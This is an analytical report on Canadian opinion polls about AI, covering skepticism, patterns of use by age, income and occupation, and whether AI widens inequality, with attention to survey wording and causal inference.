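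The Institute may have asked a single question, with people placing themselves on a scale from enthusiastic to skeptical. VOCM's report that Canadians are "more likely to view AI with skepticism than enthusiasm" would fit such a scale. But if more than half had chosen a "deeply skeptical" answer, that would have been the survey's main number, and it would be odd for both VOCM and 华侨网 to omit it while reporting smaller findings.

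The AI Perspectives Index is another candidate, but neither outlet mentions it or any of its groups, and journalists usually repeat names like "Alarmed Critics."

A summary is the most likely explanation, because both Angus Reid organizations have written this way before. The Institute referred to "deep skepticism" in June. In an article, the Angus Reid Group listed several worries that large majorities share and concluded that they "reflect broad, deeply held skepticism about where AI could lead".

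"Canadians are skeptical" is a fair summary of these results, and more useful to most readers than a list of percentages. Any single question has flaws, but Canadian opinion leans the same way across the Institute's formats, so this conclusion is safer than one that depends on a particular wording. In May, 73 per cent rejected the idea that AI is a force for good, and people preferred caution to active government adoption by 70 to 20 per cent. Even with a mixed answer available, those who expected significant job losses outnumbered those who expected significant gains by 15 to one.

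The July survey also seems to have let some people avoid taking sides. 华侨网 adds that 7 per cent thought AI would promote equality. Since 56 per cent expected more inequality, about 37 per cent must have given some other answer. The 56 per cent majority is more impressive than it would have been if everyone had had to choose between the two.

But a pollster who writes a summary also chooses which answers to include. Canadians would sound less skeptical if the summary included the answers on data centres' effect on competitiveness, and less skeptical still if it also included Leger's nearly even split on whether AI is good or harmful. Unless the pollster states a rule for choosing answers, readers cannot check the choice, and nobody can tell later whether "deep skepticism" has grown or shrunk.

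Pollsters can report a summary figure and also publish how they calculated it. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and online tools, measured overall concern about AI by averaging each participant's answers about 16 specific worries. It found that 75 per cent scored above the level for "somewhat concerned", but fewer than half reached "moderately concerned", since the median score of 2.63 was below that level. Because the calculation is public, readers can see how much the share counted as concerned depends on the threshold.

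The share who count as "deeply" skeptical also depends on where the line is drawn. In the Institute's May survey, women aged 55 and over were the most likely to reject the "force for good" statement, at 78 per cent, but only 17 per cent of them strongly disagreed. Among men under 35, 75 per cent rejected it and 28 per cent did so strongly. Which of these two groups is more skeptical depends on whether all disagreement counts or only strong disagreement. Across all adults, only 21 per cent strongly disagreed, so "deeply skeptical" can describe a majority only if it includes many people who chose the milder answer.

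## Who uses AI, how often, and why use has not removed doubt

The share of Angus Reid Institute respondents who used AI several times a day rose from 10 per cent the previous October to 16 per cent in July 2026, but the national level of doubt still depended mostly on the other 84 per cent.

### How much use has grown

In October, the Angus Reid Institute asked people how often they had used an AI platform outside work in the previous three months, and 35 per cent said they had not used one. The table separates the Institute's figures for personal use from Angus Reid's tracking figures, which also count use at work. The February figure for personal use is the share of respondents who reported any, 1,365 of 2,020.

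| Share of adults | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in three months, personal or at work | 68% | 70% | Not in the coverage |
| Any personal use in three months | 65% | About 68% | Not in the coverage |
| At least daily, personal or at work | 20% | 24% | Not in the coverage |
| Several times a day, personal or at work | 14% | 18% | Not in the coverage |
| Several times a day, personal | 10% | Not published | 16% |

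The two sets of figures are compatible because few people took up AI over the winter, but many existing users started using it more often. The share using it exactly once a day stayed at about 6 per cent, so the increase in daily use came entirely from people using it several times a day.

In October, counting use at work added 4 points to the share of adults using AI several times a day. If it also added 4 points in February, about 14 per cent of adults were using AI that often for personal reasons, and most of the rise to 16 per cent had happened by then. This estimate is rough because the overlap between heavy use at work and at home may have changed.

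Other surveys also suggest that the number of users levelled off some time ago. Social Media Lab's *Two-thirds of Canadians have experimented with generative AI* (2025) reported that two-thirds of the 1,500 adults surveyed in February and March 2025 had already tried tools that generate text or images. More than a year later, nearly half of Canadians were using such tools at least weekly, according to CareerWise's (2026) summary of Jedwab and Cukier's April survey. The Group's figure for February was about the same.

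AI use probably still has some room to grow. In February, 37 per cent of users told Angus Reid that they intended to use AI more for personal purposes over the next three months. Of those with no recent personal use, 27 per cent said they would start or were likely to consider it, which works out to about 9 per cent of all adults. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, and the 27 per cent includes people who said only that they were likely to consider using AI.

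Someone who asks AI three quick questions about dinner could count as using it "several times a day", so the category is a poor measure of what people do with AI or for how long. In February, the most common personal use was health and wellness advice, at 37 per cent of personal users, followed by meal planning and recipes at 28 per cent. The Group linked a surge in meal and fitness planning to New Year's resolutions, so part of the winter growth may have been seasonal. But in the July survey, frequent personal use was still well above its October level, which seasonal habits would not explain.

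In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, 6 per cent of Americans said they used AI "many times a day" for leisure or personal reasons. That is lower than either Canadian figure, but the results are not directly comparable because "many" suggests more frequent use than "several".

### Who uses AI most

News coverage of the July survey does not break down the 16 per cent by age or gender, so the October survey is the best guide to who they are. In October, the Angus Reid Institute found that 24 per cent of both young men and young women used AI daily outside work. Among people over 54, 41 per cent of men and 52 per cent of women had not used it in three months. Use still varied by age in April, when roughly 60 to 70 per cent of people under 45 used AI at least weekly, according to CareerWise.

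Income made almost as much difference. In October, 45 per cent of lower-income Canadians had not used AI for personal purposes in the previous three months, compared with 27 per cent of people with household incomes over $100,000. The share using it several times a week was similar for household incomes below $50,000 (24 per cent) and between $50,000 and $99,000 (27 per cent), but higher for those above $100,000 (39 per cent).

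Age and education may explain part of the income gap, since many people with low household incomes are retired and graduates tend to earn more. The Institute reports results by age, education and income separately, so its figures can't show how much income matters among people of the same age and education.

In July, people with higher incomes or a university education were more likely to say they actively used AI prompting tools, according to VOCM. That finding covers all active users, and those who use the tools several times a day may differ. Still, the heaviest users are probably also younger, richer and more educated than average.

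### Use at work

Workers aged 25 to 54 are the most likely to use generative AI in their jobs. Statistics Canada found that between September 2024 and July 2025, 27 per cent of them had done so in the previous year, compared with 10 per cent of workers aged 15 to 24 and 15 per cent of those aged 55 to 69. Many young people work in shops and restaurants, where AI has fewer uses. Once the agency accounted for occupation and similar factors, the gap between the youngest workers and those aged 25 to 54 was no longer statistically significant, but the oldest workers were still less likely to use AI.

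The adjustment had the opposite effect for gender. The same share of men and women, 22 per cent, used generative AI at work, but only because more men work in occupations where hardly anyone uses it. Within health care and social assistance, 21 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women had used it.

Graduates were still more likely to use AI than people with a high school education after the agency accounted for occupation, industry and other characteristics. This is true even in jobs where few of their colleagues use AI.

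More recent figures are higher. In March 2026, 35.9 per cent of workers said they had used generative AI at work in the previous 12 months, according to Statistics Canada's *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (2026). That figure includes workers who used it only once. *Putting AI to work* (Roach, 2026), an article for the Alberta bank ATB, gives the agency's breakdown by share of tasks. Of the workers who used generative AI, 24.9 per cent used it for almost none of their tasks, 63.5 per cent for some but not most, 8.0 per cent for most and 3.6 per cent for everything. So only about 4 per cent of all workers used it for most or all of their tasks.

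Use also varied by occupation, from 75.1 per cent of managers to 14.7 per cent of people in trades, transport and equipment operation. Doubt about AI doesn't seem to be the main reason non-users don't use it. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 56 per cent of non-users told Statistics Canada the tools did not apply to their job, 21.6 per cent said they were not interested, and only 9.8 per cent cited security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns. Some of the uninterested may have doubts they did not mention. But if most people decide whether to use AI at work based on whether it helps with the job, they can easily use it often and still be skeptical of it.

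### Active use and passive exposure

The figures so far mostly describe active use. VOCM reported that people in the July survey with lower incomes and less formal education were more likely to describe their contact with AI as passive, meaning that apps and programs showed them AI output they hadn't asked for. The difference between active and passive use matters for who benefits from AI and makes AI use hard to count.

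Someone who never opens ChatGPT but reads an AI summary at the top of every web search is often exposed to AI passively but doesn't actively use it. In the Group's February survey, that person would be among the 30 per cent who do not use AI, because the question covered only chatbots and similar tools. If asked about "interacting with AI", the same person should count as a frequent user, if they know that AI wrote the summaries.

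Many people probably use AI without knowing it. In the United States, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 21 per cent of adults said they had never used or interacted with AI in the past month. These adults all belonged to an online panel, and it is hard to spend a month on the internet without encountering some AI output. Fewer than one in 200 people answered "not sure". People who don't notice AI have no reason to feel unsure, so an "unsure" option counts only those who already suspect that they are using it. 华侨网 mentions unsure respondents in the July survey, and they are probably a small share of those who use AI unknowingly.

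Statistics Canada's figures on AI use at work are similarly odd. Twenty-two per cent of workers said they had used generative AI, but only 11 per cent said they had used natural language processing, the technology computers use to handle human language. Anyone who types a question to ChatGPT is using both. The agency listed them separately, which may have led people to choose one. The answers also depend on whether people recognize the technology by its name.

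Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026) excludes passive exposure to AI where possible. The Australian pollster's figure for Google's Gemini counts only active use of the tool, not AI embedded in other products. This measures more clearly what people choose to do, but it misses much of the AI in their lives.

Passive exposure could also have contributed to the rise from 10 to 16 per cent. If some people count AI features in their phones and search engines as "using AI", the share will grow as companies add these features and as people learn to recognize them. In October, the Institute asked about using an AI platform, which makes this less likely if it asked the same question in July.

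People who encounter AI only passively might well be more skeptical than active users. They see customer-service bots that cannot solve their problems and fake pictures in their news feeds, but they don't use AI for help with tasks such as writing a cover letter. The Institute could test this by comparing the two groups' answers about AI's long-term effects. The news reports compare the groups only by income and education.

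### What frequent users think

VOCM says that familiarity with AI does not necessarily ease concern, and cites the share of all respondents who worry about AI's effect on thinking skills. That figure can't show whether familiarity eases concern, because it doesn't compare people who know AI well with people who don't.

In October, the Angus Reid Institute asked whether people trusted AI for information on four subjects. On each, at least three in ten of those who were very familiar with AI did not trust it. Young men were the group most likely to use AI, yet most of them fell into the two most skeptical groups on the Institute's AI Perspectives Index. Use and attitude are still related, since Cautious Users, who are less negative, were more likely to use AI than the skeptical groups.

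Eliopoulos writes that concern in the tracking study remains "elevated" among frequent users but gives no figures for them. Their concern could be as high as that of non-users, or somewhat lower but still high.

The Annenberg survey gives the actual numbers, though for Americans. It is based on interviews with 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, around the time of the Canadian release, and groups them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users one to a few times. The table shows the share of each group who expected a negative effect over the next ten years, then the share who expected a positive one.

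| Expected effect of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States | 54% / 9% | 40% / 14% | 29% / 29% |
| On jobs | 58% / 7% | 59% / 10% | 57% / 16% |
| On personal privacy and data security | 68% / 6% | 69% / 6% | 69% / 7% |
| On the accuracy of online news and information | 57% / 7% | 50% / 10% | 49% / 19% |
| On education and skills | 49% / 14% | 42% / 23% | 31% / 44% |

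Heavy users were much less negative than non-users about AI's overall effect on the country, but only as many expected a positive effect as a negative one, and 37 per cent expected the two to balance. They expected harm to jobs and privacy about as often as non-users did. Non-users were more often unsure, so those with an opinion were a little more negative than the table suggests.

If Canadians are similar, using AI has not removed their doubt, but frequent users doubt it less. The gap between frequent users and others is largest where people can see a direct benefit, such as learning, and disappears where the harm would come from what companies do with jobs or data. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 60 per cent of heavy users opposed new data centres in their area, close to the 64 per cent of non-users who did.

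The link between using AI and being hopeful about it is less clear when age is considered. Young Americans used AI more than those aged 65 and over, but 47 per cent of those under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 per cent of the older group. Canada has the same pattern. In May, the Angus Reid Institute found that men and women under 35 were about twice as likely as men aged 55 and over to strongly disagree that AI is a force for good. These older men were the most likely to agree, at 32 per cent.

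People who use AI doubt it less than non-users do, even though young people use it more and are more worried about it. Young people's worry has causes other than how much they use AI, such as having most of their working lives ahead of them. Among people of the same age, the difference in doubt between heavy users and non-users would probably be even larger than in the table.

### Why people use AI they have doubts about

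One common explanation, which Eliopoulos offers, is that AI's benefits are personal while its harms fall on society. Half of the people who use AI for personal reasons use it for personal growth or relationships, and 41 per cent use it to help plan purchases. Anyone who stopped would lose that help without reducing the amount of misinformation online, so it is not contradictory to use AI while wishing it were less widespread. Canadian HR Reporter cites a survey by the technology company Adaptavist in which 36 per cent of workers said they would remove generative AI tools from the world if they could, though some of them probably use the tools anyway.

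Americans, at least, are not generally optimistic about AI in their own lives, which weakens this explanation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. Those figures include non-users, and "day-to-day lives" could cover a lost job or a higher electricity bill as well as using a chatbot. But in the Annenberg survey, even heavy users expected AI to harm personal privacy. A better version of the explanation is that people separate the tasks AI helps them with from effects they can't control, some of which are personal.

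Another possibility is that employers are making people use AI, which would explain how someone could use it every day without liking it. Canadian HR Reporter refers to a "surging number" of employers who require it. But VOCM describes the July increase as personal use, which employers do not control. Employers could still have contributed indirectly if people learned to use AI at work and then started using it at home.

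Even at work, much AI use seems to be the workers' own idea. Statistics Canada reports that 22 per cent of workers had used generative AI, while only 12 per cent of businesses reported using AI. The comparison is imperfect, because each business counts once regardless of its size, and larger firms tend to use AI more. In a survey of Canadian workers in Canadian HR Reporter's *Nearly half of Canadian workers feel guilty using AI at work*, 34 per cent said they hide their AI use from their employer. This is better evidence, because workers would have little reason to hide something their employer had told them to do. In the same survey, 43 per cent felt guilty about using AI to produce work, so some people have doubts about their own use as well as about AI in general.

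Users could also stay skeptical because they have seen AI make errors first-hand, such as inventing facts. This fits the October finding that many people who know AI well don't trust it on some subjects. Yet in the Annenberg survey, heavy users were somewhat less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the accuracy of online information. If seeing errors were a major source of doubt, heavy users should be more likely to expect this harm, unless the people most annoyed by errors had stopped using AI. Errors probably explain some people's caution about particular answers better than they explain doubt about AI's effects on society.

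The last explanation is that the growth came mainly from people who were already comfortable with AI. The tracking figures fit this well, since frequent use rose much faster than the number of users. Most of the new heavy users must have been lighter users before, and in the American data light users were already less negative than non-users. Angus Reid also found that people who use AI more often trust it more. If people with favourable views simply used AI more often, there would be no reason for national doubt to fall.

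These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different people. Growth among existing users and the weaker form of the personal-benefit explanation have the most support. Employer pressure has the least support as an explanation for the July rise in personal use.

### What unchanged doubt can hide

Heavy use of AI can rise without changing how many people doubt it. Suppose a town has 100 adults, 60 of whom doubt that AI's long-term effects will be good. In October, 10 adults use AI several times a day, including 4 of the doubters. By July, 16 do, but nobody has changed their mind about AI, so there are still 60 doubters.

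| | October | July, if none of the 6 new heavy users is a doubter | July, if all 6 are doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters among heavy users | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Doubters among everyone else | 56 of 90 (62%) | 56 of 84 (67%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Doubters in the town | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The share of doubters among heavy users can change just because new people join the group, even if no one changes their mind. If none of the new heavy users are doubters, the share falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and heavy use wrongly appears to reassure people. If all of them are doubters, it rises to 63 per cent, and heavy use wrongly appears to put people off AI.

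In the Annenberg surveys, heavy users fell from 38 to 34 per cent of American adults between the February–March and June–July waves, while the share of heavy users who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country rose from 23 to 29 per cent. Heavy users may have become more hopeful, or the less hopeful ones may have cut back. With about 500 heavy users in each wave, the change could also be due to chance.

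Conversely, a constant total can hide people changing their minds. If five people in the invented town stopped doubting AI after using it more and five others started doubting it after reading the news, the total would still be 60.

Heavy use could change many users' minds without visibly moving a national poll. Suppose that 6 per cent of adults went from light to heavy use and adopted the views of heavy users in the Annenberg table. The share of them expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country would fall from 40 to 29 per cent. Across all adults, that is a drop of 0.06 × 11, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. If they had all started as non-users, the drop would be 1.5 points. The Institute's surveys are too small to detect either change. Canadians' continued skepticism while heavy use rose by 6 points is therefore very weak evidence that using AI doesn't change people's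 minds.

Daily Hive's *Most B.C. residents feel AI risks outweigh benefits and worry about discrimination* (2026) reported that more British Columbians are using AI and more are highly concerned about its risks. The two groups could be the same people or mostly different ones.

### Why a single survey cannot show that use changes opinion

When AI users in a survey are more favourable toward AI than non-users, there are at least three possible explanations. Using AI may have made people more favourable, favourable people may have been more willing to use it, or something else, such as education or type of work, may have led to both. If a survey measures each person's use and opinion only once, its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

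In its study of Canadians and AI, the consulting firm EY (2026) found that people who already use AI are much more open than non-users to letting it make decisions on their behalf. EY concluded that exposure, not persuasion, is the strongest driver of acceptance. It overlooked that the same gap would appear if exposure had no effect and people who disliked the idea of AI making decisions had avoided using it.

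The Institute and the Group survey new people each time, so their results show change in the country as a whole but not in individuals. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves. Pollsters can use such data to check whether people who started using AI more became less negative than people whose use stayed the same, but the published report gives only the change across all respondents. The share expecting a negative effect on the United States went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent.

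Surveying the same people over time still leaves some doubt about causes. Someone who loses an office job may stop using AI and become gloomier about it, without either change causing the other. The most convincing test would be an experiment that gives a random half of participants free access to AI and training, then compares the two groups' opinions some months later.

### More people expect AI to make life easier

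One trend suggests that Canadians' attitudes softened as AI use grew. The share who agreed that AI will make life easier for everyone rose from 31 per cent in October to 35 per cent in February. Angus Reid suggested that increased use was helping people recognize AI's practical benefits.

That is plausible, and the share using AI several times a day also rose by 4 points over those months. But this doesn't show that the same people were behind both changes. To account for the whole rise, every additional heavy user would have had to switch from disagreeing to agreeing, and some of them surely agreed already. Much of the change probably came from lighter users, or from people who had heard good things about AI from friends or colleagues.

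People can also expect AI to make life easier without expecting it to turn out well in the long term. Most Canadians still expected AI to make people too dependent on technology. Someone could start using AI to plan meals and write emails, find that it makes life easier, and worry more about dependence as a result. Even after the rise, 65 per cent of Canadians disagreed that AI will make life easier for everyone.

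## Whether AI widens inequality: the answers and the evidence

In the July survey, 56 per cent of respondents said AI is more likely to create inequality in society, and 68 per cent rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from it. The evidence for unequal opportunity is stronger than the evidence that AI will increase inequality, because researchers know far more about who uses AI than about how it affects jobs and pay.

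### What people said in July

华侨网 reported that 7 per cent expected AI to promote equality. VOCM gave the 56 and 68 per cent figures but not this one, so the only source is the 华侨网 article, and the site states in a disclaimer that it has not verified the article's contents. The article's other figures match VOCM's, so 7 per cent is probably right, but it needs checking against the Institute's own tables. Even if the true figure were 10 per cent, people who expect more inequality would outnumber those who expect less by more than five to one.

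Since 56 per cent of respondents said AI is more likely to create inequality and 68 per cent rejected equal opportunity, at least 24 per cent must have given both answers. At least 12 per cent must have rejected equal opportunity without saying that AI is more likely to create inequality. Their position makes sense if they think opportunities were unequal long before AI and expect AI to change little.

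"The same opportunity" is also a strict standard. Few people would say that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from universities or the stock market, so some of the 68 per cent may have been thinking of inequality in Canada generally more than of AI.

Some uses of AI do help people who have less. CIRA's *2026 Internet Trends* (2026), a survey of 2,000 Canadians for the organization that manages the .ca domain, found that 45 per cent of people who had used generative AI in the past year at least sometimes asked AI tools for advice on health, money or legal issues. That is about a fifth of everyone surveyed. If it is correct, a free answer about a tenancy dispute is worth more to someone who cannot afford a lawyer than to someone who has one.

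### The "prosperity gap" is a different question

In October 2025, 78 per cent of Canadians told the Angus Reid Institute that AI will create a prosperity gap between people who are comfortable using it and people who are not. The July figure of 56 per cent does not show that worry about inequality had fallen since then.

The October question was about comfort with AI, while the July one was about inequality across society. Suppose a shop assistant who earns $40,000 a year learns to use AI and finds a job that pays $50,000. A lawyer who earns $150,000 refuses to use it, loses clients and ends up with $130,000. The person comfortable with AI has benefited, as the 78 per cent expected, but the gap between their incomes has shrunk from $110,000 to $80,000.

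This example is unusual because people who are comfortable with AI already tend to be better off. In October, 15 per cent of people in the top income bracket were "AI Optimists" on the Institute's index, compared with 8 per cent in the lowest. If comfort with AI keeps rising with income, the kind of prosperity gap described in October would also make incomes more unequal.

The answer choices probably differed too. The October release reports the 78 per cent figure alongside statements that people agreed or disagreed with, while the July question apparently let people choose neither side.

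### Three ways AI could widen gaps

"AI creates inequality" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Unequal access to AI can widen inequality even if AI helps every user equally. People with office jobs, degrees and money start using AI earlier. They get more done or learn new skills, employers reward them, and people who don't use AI fall behind.

Some people may gain more than others from the same AI tool. AI increases skilled people's lead if they are better at asking questions and spotting bad answers, but reduces that lead if it gives beginners advice that experts already know.

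AI can widen inequality through unequal losses. Employers find that AI can do part of a job, so they hire fewer people for it or pay less. The savings go to the firm's owners, customers or remaining staff. Someone can lose in this way without ever using AI, or despite using it very well.

Canadian data best support the claim that access to AI is unequal, at least if access means actual use. The evidence on gains is mixed. There is some evidence of losses among young workers, but it comes from the United States.

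### Access: large gaps in use, fewer barriers

Richer Canadians use AI more in their personal lives, and the Institute found in October that the income gap is even wider for use at work. Narrative Research's *Canadians are widely using AI-based tools and services* (2026), a later poll, also found that higher-income households were notably more likely to use AI tools.

The gap by education is larger. In Statistics Canada's 2024–25 survey, graduates were five times as likely to have used generative AI at work as people who had not gone beyond high school. The kind of work people do explains part of this gap. In jobs that usually require a degree, 44 per cent of workers had used generative AI, compared with 3 per cent in jobs with no formal educational requirements.

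Users are also concentrated in a few industries. Professional and technical services, education, and finance and real estate employed a quarter of all workers but about half of those who used generative AI. That implies a usage rate of about 43 per cent in those industries and 15 per cent everywhere else. The rate in hotels and restaurants was 5 per cent.

These gaps might close as AI spreads, but newer figures are mixed. In the 2024–25 survey, 52 per cent of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had used generative AI, 30 points above the national average of 22 per cent. By March 2026 their share had reached 65.6 per cent, according to Canadian HR Reporter, again 30 points above the average. Other workers are catching up in relative terms, since the share in these services went from 2.4 times the average to 1.8 times, but the gap in percentage points has not yet narrowed.

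Lack of awareness is no longer much of an obstacle to using AI, since 93.4 per cent of workers told Statistics Canada in March that they had heard of generative AI tools. When CIRA asked non-users why they did not use AI, the most common reasons were no interest (41 per cent), no need (40 per cent) and distrust (37 per cent). Only 17 per cent said they did not want to pay, and 17 per cent said they did not know how AI works. Even if nobody gave both of those answers, these two groups would make up only about a third of non-users, or about one in six of everyone surveyed.

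The know-how barrier has also shrunk quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of everyone surveyed who didn't use AI and said they did not know how it works halved, from about 16 to 8 per cent. There were fewer non-users, and the share of them who gave this answer fell from 21 to 17 per cent. CIRA changed the wording of the question slightly over that period, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

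Much of the gap in use therefore comes from choice, or from having a job where AI is not much help, but the gap can still do harm. A cleaner who says that AI is no use at work may be right, and will still miss out on any pay rise that goes to people whose jobs it does help. "No interest" can also mean that nobody has shown the person an interesting use for AI. The figures cover all non-users, and cost probably matters more to those with low incomes, particularly if the best versions of AI tools still require a subscription.

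Estimates of how many Canadians use AI should be treated with caution because surveys disagree widely. CIRA found that 46 per cent of Canadians had used generative AI in the past year, while 70 per cent told the Angus Reid Group in February that they had used AI in just the previous three months. The questions differed, and some people may not recognize ChatGPT as "generative AI", but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 24-point gap. If CIRA's figure is closer to the truth, many more Canadians are missing out on AI's benefits than the Angus Reid surveys imply.

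### Gains: beginners often benefit most

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce gaps comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read the customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Some agents got the assistant months before others, so the economists could compare the two groups.

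Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. This is probably because the software had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners.

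The results were different for small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of entrepreneurs an AI business adviser they could message. On average, it made no difference to how their businesses performed. Businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15 to 20 per cent, while those that had been struggling did about 8 to 10 per cent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems.

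The kind of task may explain why the two results differ. A support agent answers questions that colleagues have already answered well thousands of times, and finds out quickly whether a suggestion works. A business owner who asks how to save a failing shop gets general advice, has to decide which parts to follow, and may not learn for months whether the choice was right. If so, AI would narrow gaps in routine work and widen them where the outcome depends on the user's judgment. Two studies are not enough to establish this, and they also differed in country and tool.

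Even if beginners always gained the most from AI, inequality could grow across the economy because people in some jobs use it much more than people in others. *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), makes this point about a survey whose results seemed to contradict the experiments. The experiments measure effects within one firm or occupation and implicitly assume that everyone there uses AI.

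Both can be true. Suppose pay rises with output, and AI raises the output of a new office worker a lot, an experienced one slightly, and a shop worker not at all.

| Worker | Uses AI | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New office worker | Yes | $20 | $26 |
| Experienced office worker | Yes | $30 | $31 |
| Shop worker | No | $15 | $15 |

The gap within the office falls from $10 to $5, but the gap between the average office worker and the shop worker grows from $10 to $13.50. An economist who studied only the office would report that AI reduces inequality and miss the wider gap with the shop worker. In reality, pay may not follow output at all, since an employer can keep the extra profit.

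AI also directs some workers more than they direct it. Among workers who had used generative AI, 23 per cent told Statistics Canada that automated software or computer procedures set their pace of work, compared with 42 per cent of those who worked with automated storage and retrieval systems, the kind found in warehouses. The agency suggests that generative AI mostly supports workers, who control how they use it. Warehouse jobs may have been fast-paced before automation, so the difference doesn't prove that automation made them worse. But it does mean that "using AI at work" covers very different experiences, which averages of AI's benefits can hide.

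### Losses: early signs among young workers

Many Canadians who expect AI to widen inequality probably have jobs in mind. The Angus Reid Institute found in May that 79 per cent of respondents supported higher taxes on companies that replace employees with AI. Among people who told CIRA they were concerned about generative AI, the share who cited job losses rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, the largest increase of any reason listed.

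Canadian research does not yet show whether they are right. In June, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) described AI's effect on employment as still unclear. The agency's January article, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), notes in its introduction that the labour market has changed a great deal in recent years for several reasons, including the pandemic. This is one of the main difficulties in isolating AI's effect. A fall in hiring after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 could be due to AI, higher interest rates, or firms having hired too many people in 2021.

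The most reassuring Canadian figure is that 89.4 per cent of businesses that integrated AI in 2025 reported no related change in employment. It comes from *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* (Wyonch, 2026), a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank. About 12 per cent of businesses were using AI at the time, so only a little over 1 per cent of all businesses would have changed their staffing because of it, and some of those may have hired more people.

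However, that figure counts businesses rather than workers, so a bank has the same weight as a florist. A firm that replaced departing juniors with an equal number of experienced people could truthfully report no change in staffing. The figure also excludes jobs lost at competitors that never adopted AI.

The strongest evidence of losses comes from American payroll records. Wyonch cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It estimated a 16 per cent relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

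The 16 per cent decline is relative to young workers in less exposed jobs. If their number grew from 100 to 110, for example, the number in exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 92. The comparison is meant to remove the effect of anything that hit all young workers equally, such as a slow economy. It can't fully remove a shock that hit the exposed occupations in particular, and software firms did cut back sharply after their pandemic hiring boom. But such a shock should have hurt experienced programmers too, and their employment did not fall. AI is therefore a plausible cause, perhaps because it can do the simpler tasks that firms used to give to new graduates.

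Canada's youth unemployment rate does not show whether the same thing is happening there. It fell 0.7 points to 12.7 per cent in June 2026, according to Canadian Electrical Wholesaler's *Labour Force Survey, June 2026* (2026), a repost of official data. Canadian Electrical Wholesaler's *Labour Force Survey, July 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 15.1 per cent for students who planned to return to school in the fall, down 2.4 points from a year earlier. These figures are evidence against a general collapse in work for young people. But they also reflect summer jobs in restaurants, which are among the businesses that use generative AI least, so they could easily improve even if computer science graduates faced a shortage of first jobs.

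Workers can also lose through lower pay. Wyonch cites British research which found that the wage premium on AI-exposed tasks, meaning the extra pay that goes with them, fell by 12 per cent between 2017 and 2024. A premium of 25 per cent, for example, would have fallen to 22 per cent. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can explain only part of the drop. And if the people who do these tasks earn more than average, a smaller premium makes wages more equal.

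Sources disagree about who loses. Wyonch writes that Black and Indigenous Canadians, younger workers and people with less education are overrepresented in jobs that are easy to automate. Statistics Canada cites earlier research that found workers with more education are more likely to have jobs in which AI could replace or assist with some of their tasks. Both can be correct, because older forms of automation took over routine and manual work, while generative AI writes, summarizes and codes. If it mainly assists graduates, the gap between them and everyone else will grow. If it replaces them, the gap could shrink because graduates would be worse off.

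### Does AI only inherit inequality?

Wyonch accepts that AI's effects will be uneven but denies that the technology is to blame. Disadvantaged groups were concentrated in vulnerable jobs well before AI was a serious commercial product, because of long-standing employment and economic gaps. In the memo's words, "AI inherits the inequality; it does not create it." The remedy would then be the traditional one of education, training and better labour-market policy, and restricting AI would leave the causes untouched. (The C.D. Howe Institute takes no corporate positions on policy, so this is Wyonch's argument and not the institute's.)

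The argument is fairly strong. The gap in AI use by education follows a decades-old divide in the job market, and banning chatbots would not make anyone better educated. Wyonch also points out that AI can sometimes do better than the people it replaces. In a 2025 working paper, Zhou tested large language models on 12,000 old American job advertisements, and every model's selections were at least as fair as the human benchmarks. But most of the models favoured minority candidates, which fits poorly with Wyonch's description of AI as a "neutral instrument". Fair selection also does not make up for having fewer jobs to apply for.

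The main weakness is that a gap can predate AI and still grow because of it. Suppose graduates earn $10 an hour more than other workers for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI then raises graduates' pay by another $3 because they are the ones who use it, the gap grows to $13, and AI caused $3 of it. Wyonch nearly concedes this by recommending more training as a way of "bridging the widening gaps". A respondent in the July survey who foresaw the extra $3 would reasonably have answered that AI creates inequality.

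The American payroll findings are even harder to describe as inherited inequality. Before 2022, young people starting out as software developers had degrees, good salaries and excellent prospects. If some of them have lost their first job to AI while their older colleagues kept theirs, the gap is largely new, and more education is an odd remedy for recent graduates. Wyonch does recommend job-specific training for early-career workers, which may help individuals compete for the remaining junior jobs but won't by itself give firms a reason to create more.

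## Critical thinking and telling real content from AI-generated content

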